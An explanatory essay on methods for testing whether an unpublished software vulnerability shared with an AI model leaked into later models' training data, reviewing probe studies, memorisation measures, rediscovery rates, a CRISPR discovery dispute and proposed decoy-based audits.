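A completion probe gives a model the beginning of a document and checks whether it supplies the rest. In *VEX-BENCH*, Shi, Tsien and colleagues (2026) used one to check their benchmark of 75 cases, in which agents judge whether a known flaw in a software component affects a larger project. They built the cases from public proposals for code changes, which the models might have seen in training. For the probe, they chose 19 proposals written before the models' training cutoffs and asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 to continue each one without web access.

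One of the 38 continuations matched the original for ten tokens, because the original repeated the proposal's title, which the researchers had put in the prompt. They also read the discussions attached to all 75 proposals and found that none contained the answer their experts had assigned, so even perfect recall would not have directly revealed the answers. A Ferrybox session is more dangerous in this respect because it contains the answer.

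In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) ran a larger probe on PrimeVul, a dataset of real flaws in C and C++ programs. They gave seven models the name of a project, the identifier of a code change and the first half of the change's description. In a second round, they gave the models the first half of a function instead. Each model attempted 100 descriptions and 100 functions, and none produced a match, even when a 75% overlap in words counted as one. To check whether safety training was suppressing memorised text, they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo further on 1,000 complete descriptions, but it still reproduced none of the originals.

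If 100 attempts produce no matches, the true match rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. For 38 attempts without a genuine match, the limit is about 8%, assuming the attempts were independent. More importantly, a negative result rules out only recitation in response to the prompts used. The model may still have seen the text and may have learned what it was about.

Evertz and colleagues call their result strong evidence that leakage is unlikely in this case. That seems too confident, because models rarely recite text they have seen only a few times. They also searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for the projects in PrimeVul and found nothing. But they searched only the snapshots listed in the 2020 GPT-3 paper, while the models they tested date from 2024 and 2025.

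### Identifier-only probes

*Sifting the Noise* tests an even narrower kind of memory. Three models received only the name of a test case, such as BenchmarkTest00171, and had to predict whether the case was vulnerable. They were right 51.6%, 51.0% and 49.8% of the time. In the full benchmark, 1,415 of 2,740 cases are vulnerable, so a model that always answered "vulnerable" would also score 51.6%.

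This rules out a memorised list linking names to answers, or at least one good enough to raise the score noticeably. A model might still recognise the code itself. The researchers also searched 15,636 agent logs for phrases such as "training data" and "memorized" and found no claim of having seen the cases before. That adds little evidence, because models have no reliable record of their own training.

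The equivalent test for Ferrybox would be to ask a new model, without showing it any code, whether Ferrybox has a serious flaw and where. An answer that named the right function and the declared length would suggest a leak, but advice to check how Ferrybox reads incoming files would not, because that is a sensible guess about any program that imports documents.

### Flaws from before and after the cutoff

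If models rely on memory, they should do better on flaws published before their training cutoff. *PentestEval* tests this with 208 public CVEs and 83 weaknesses that were undisclosed or had no CVE number. For each of nine models, it compares results on tasks involving CVEs from before the model's cutoff with results on all other tasks. The figures below average the published differences across the models.

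| Task | Older CVEs minus the rest | Models that scored higher on older CVEs |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering possible weaknesses | +0.20 | 9 of 9 |
| Discarding those that don't apply | +0.09 | 7 of 9 |
| Choosing what to attack next | +0.14 | 7 of 9 |
| Writing an exploit that works | −0.49 | 0 of 9 |
| Correcting a broken exploit | −0.21 | 1 of 9 |

*PentestEval* concludes that older CVEs gave no consistent advantage across the stages and that exposure probably had a limited effect. Within individual stages, though, the differences were consistent, with all nine models better at gathering older CVEs but worse at exploiting them.

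The models exploited older CVEs less often, which memorization can't explain. They were better at gathering older CVEs, but memorization may not be the reason for that either. They gathered weaknesses through web searches, and a CVE has an organized public record, while an insecure setting may appear only in a forum post. The two groups therefore differ in kind as well as age. Only one of the 12 scenarios contains a flaw with no public documentation, and no model identified it.

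*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) makes a similar comparison for agents that review code. After adjustment, four of the five models it could test found slightly fewer flaws from after their cutoff than from before it, and one found slightly more, but none of the differences was statistically distinguishable from zero. The study adds that the date of a fix does not establish whether a model trained on the flaw.

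A negative result here rules out a large average advantage across many public flaws. A model could still have memorized one of them completely, because one extra success barely changes an average over hundreds of cases.

### Deliberate leakage

Researchers can be sure of what a model has seen if they train it themselves. Evertz and colleagues trained a small code model, CodeT5+, to recognise vulnerable functions in three datasets. They then trained versions with 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of the test cases mixed into the training data. Leaking 20% raised the F1 score by 0.08 to 0.11, and the score continued to rise almost in proportion to the share leaked.

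This shows that leaked answers can inflate a score. But the small model trained on the leaked cases ten times, in exactly the format of the test, while a Ferrybox session would be a tiny part of a large, varied training set. If the scores had stayed flat, that would have ruled out a benefit only for that model under those conditions, and it would have provided no evidence about any provider's training data.

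The Ferrybox researcher could still run a similar experiment by training a local open-weight model on the session, once or many times, and measuring how much more often it finds the flaw. The details of the flaw would stay in the laboratory, and the result would give a rough idea of how much a leak through training could help a model find it.

### Marker strings and membership inference

A marker string is a random sequence that someone plants in a document so that they can look for it in later models. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2019) introduced a way to measure how well a model has memorised one in *The Secret Sharer*. They call the measure exposure:

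exposure = log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank of the planted string)

The rank is the string's position when all possible strings are sorted by their probability under the model, most probable first. There are a billion possible nine-digit numbers, so if the planted one ranks first, its exposure is about 30 bits. A number the model has never seen would typically rank somewhere in the middle, with an exposure of about 1 bit.

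A researcher could add such a number to a comment in the Ferrybox file before the test. Finding it in a later model would be very strong evidence of a leak, since a model can't deduce a random number. Not finding it would rule out only strong memorisation of that number, because a filter might have removed the comment, or the model might have learned the flaw but not the number. If the provider doesn't disclose the model's probabilities, the researcher can't calculate the number's rank and can only ask the model to complete the comment.

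Membership inference is an attempt to detect training without a marker. The tester compares how well a model predicts a text with how well it predicts similar texts it hasn't seen. An unusually good prediction suggests that the text was in the training data. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested several such methods on open models of up to 12 billion parameters and found that, in most settings, the methods barely outperformed random guessing. They attribute this partly to the size of the training sets and the small number of times a model sees each text. A negative result from such a weak test is therefore almost no evidence that the model wasn't trained on the text.

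### Public benchmarks and a single secret

These tests mostly help people worried about public benchmarks. These benchmarks have hundreds of test cases, so a modest effect of memorisation can show up in an average. Copies of the cases may exist in many places online, which makes memorisation more likely, and the tester can search public archives for them. Contamination is also common. Evertz and colleagues reviewed 72 papers on language models and security and judged that 47 had, or probably had, some form of data leakage. Only ten of the 47 discussed it.

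The Ferrybox researcher has only one security flaw to test with, no comparison group and no access to the model's weights. Angulo and colleagues argue that probing a closed model from outside cannot verify that material is absent from its training data, so a truthful report will often have to say "unknown".

Probing can also cause the leak it is meant to detect, because a completion probe that contains half the exploit sends that half to the provider again. The researcher should therefore start with a question that reveals almost nothing and ask a more specific one only if the answer gives a reason to.

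None of these studies looked for a customer's unpublished vulnerability in a later model, so they can't show whether such a leak has ever happened or how often.

### Learned or worked out

Suppose a new model finds the still-secret Ferrybox flaw. It may have learned about the flaw from training on the researcher's session, or it may have worked it out from the code. How strongly the finding suggests a leak depends on how often a model that was not trained on the session would find the same flaw.

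Bayes' rule makes this precise:

P(leak | success) = P(leak) × P(success | leak) / P(success)

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the session leaked into training, and that the model finds the flaw 90% of the time after a leak and 2% of the time without one. Out of 10,000 such cases, 100 involve a leak, and the model succeeds in 90 of them. It also succeeds in 198 of the 9,900 cases without a leak. Therefore, 90 of the 288 successes, or 31%, involved a leak.

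If an uncontaminated model succeeds 40% of the time, there are 3,960 successes without a leak. The chance of a leak after a success is then 90 out of 4,050, or about 2%, which is only slightly higher than before the test.

All of these inputs are illustrative. The 90% is generous, given how little models retain from a single exposure. If it were 30%, the chance of a leak after a success would fall from 31% to 13%. The same uncertainty makes a failure less reassuring. If an uncontaminated model succeeds 2% of the time, a failure lowers the chance of a leak from 1% to 0.1% when a leak leads to success 90% of the time, but only to 0.7% when it does so 30% of the time.

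### How often a second party finds the same flaw

Before AI agents existed, studies measured how often people rediscovered vulnerabilities. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) estimated that 15 to 20% of the vulnerabilities in its data were found independently by at least two parties within a year. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) studied a private collection of exploits and estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of the underlying flaws in a year. These rates are probably too low for flaws that AI models can find.

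Reports from 2026 point to more rediscovery, which Anthropic has also noticed. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Bagnall, 2026) quotes Clemens Lang of Red Hat, who describes several independent groups using language models and reporting the same issue while it was under embargo.

*HoF-Bench* (2026) tests whether ten models can find 95 vulnerabilities that AI systems originally discovered. The best model found 65 (68%) in four passes. Forty runs across all the models together found 84. The success rate is probably higher than it would be for vulnerabilities in general, because AI had already found all of these. The CVEs are also public, which could help any model trained after their publication.

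*AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes another comparison, which found very little overlap. The vendor Echo ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 on three widely used open-source projects. Of the 121 potential issues left after Echo removed duplicates and false alarms, 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two and one by all three. If one model found an issue, the chance that a given other model also found it was therefore about 16%.

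The two results don't necessarily conflict. *HoF-Bench* measures how often models find flaws on a fixed list, while Echo counted whichever flaws each model reported from a large pool. Chance also affects the results. In 62% of the cases where a model in *HoF-Bench* found a flaw at least once, it missed the same flaw in at least one of four identical passes.

In *PROBE* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna searched for the same bugs nine times. Another model's chance of finding a bug ranged from 5% for bugs Luna never found to 87% for bugs it found every time. Valsorda's case against long embargoes is therefore much stronger for the bugs that Luna found every time.

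The table uses these rates as the success rate of an uncontaminated model and again assumes a 1% prior chance of a leak and a 90% chance of success after a leak.

| Source of the rate | Uncontaminated model succeeds | Chance of a leak after a success |
|---|---|---|
| *PROBE*, bug never found in nine runs | 5% | 15% |
| Echo, issue that one other model found | 16% | 5% |
| *HoF-Bench*, best model in four passes | 68% | 1.3% |
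| *PROBE*, bug found in all nine runs | 87% | 1.0% |

The researcher can estimate how often a model finds the Ferrybox flaw without a leak by running an open-weight model downloaded before the first test. That model can't have learned the flaw from the session. If it finds the flaw in most of nine runs, a hosted model's later success is no reason to suspect a leak.

If the local model never finds the flaw, the newer model may simply be better. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, GPT-6 Sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol missed and missed only four that the older model found, with the same harness and reasoning effort. A success would be more surprising on one of the 23 flaws that all eight agents in the main comparison missed. If the agents' errors were independent, all eight would be expected to miss far fewer of the same flaws.

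A new harness can have the same effect. PentesterLab (2026) summarises a test by Eddie Zhang on a flaw in phpIPAM, a web application, when no advisory, patch or write-up was public. An autonomous agent missed the flaw after almost 12 hours and 60 million tokens, and leading models found it inconsistently. A local model found it every time with a simple harness that checked the code file by file. A researcher who changed both the harness and the model between two Ferrybox tests could easily mistake better coverage for a leak.

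### The dispute over a CRISPR-like enzyme

A dispute in biology raised the same question in September 2026. Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists adapted for editing genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, objected that the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN reported the dispute in October in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

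Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. According to the New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team could not access them.

The resemblance between the findings is not enough to show whether the Copenhagen work leaked through training. The agents may have found the system independently, since other biologists can presumably search the same kind of database. People may have steered the agents towards it, with or without knowing about the Copenhagen work. The work may also have leaked through training, though Anthropic denies this. Its denial presumably covers only the particular model or accounts involved, because its consumer terms allow training on some chats.

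Outsiders would need different evidence for each explanation. The instructions that Anthropic's staff gave the agents would show how much the staff steered the search. Repeating the search with a model trained before the Copenhagen team first used Claude would test whether the agents needed the team's work. Only the training records could show directly whether the training data included the transcripts. A security researcher whose flaw turned up in a new model's output would want the same three kinds of evidence.

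### What better evidence would look like

Researchers could test for leaks by planting decoy flaws in programs that nobody uses and sending each decoy through only one channel, such as one provider's API under one type of account. If a later model reproduced details of a decoy, the researchers would know which channel to investigate. The decoys should pass through realistic agent sessions, with the usual repetition and explanations, because a single short prompt might leave no trace in a model even if a real test would.

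Matched controls would show how often a model can work out such flaws unaided. The researchers might write 40 decoys of similar difficulty, choose 20 at random to send, and keep the other 20 on a disconnected machine. Months later, they would give all 40 programs to a new model. If it found 12 of the decoys they had sent and four of the controls, a difference that large would arise by chance about 1% of the time. The test would expose the controls, so each new round would need a fresh set.

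This comparison could detect a provider that routinely trained on such sessions, but it would probably miss an accident that affected one session in 20. To detect such an accident, testers should give each decoy a detail that nobody can deduce, such as a hidden six-digit password chosen at random. An uncontaminated model would guess it about once in a million attempts. If the estimated chance of a leak was 1% beforehand, a correct first guess would raise it to 99%, even if a leaked session taught the model the password only 1% of the time, while a wrong guess would leave the estimate almost unchanged.

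A provider could let an outside auditor check whether the session entered its training data by searching for fragments of the Ferrybox file. Ordinary security audits don't include this search. The researcher could take part without handing over the file, by cutting it into overlapping fragments, hashing each one and giving the auditor only the hashes. The auditor would compare them with hashes of training data fragments cut the same way. The fragments have to be long enough that nobody can guess their contents and check the guess against the hash.

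The auditor should also plant a few known documents in the data to confirm that the search finds them. A clean result would then rule out unaltered copies in the data searched. A search for matching fragments would miss rewritten versions, so the auditor would also need records that trace each training document to the conversation it came from.
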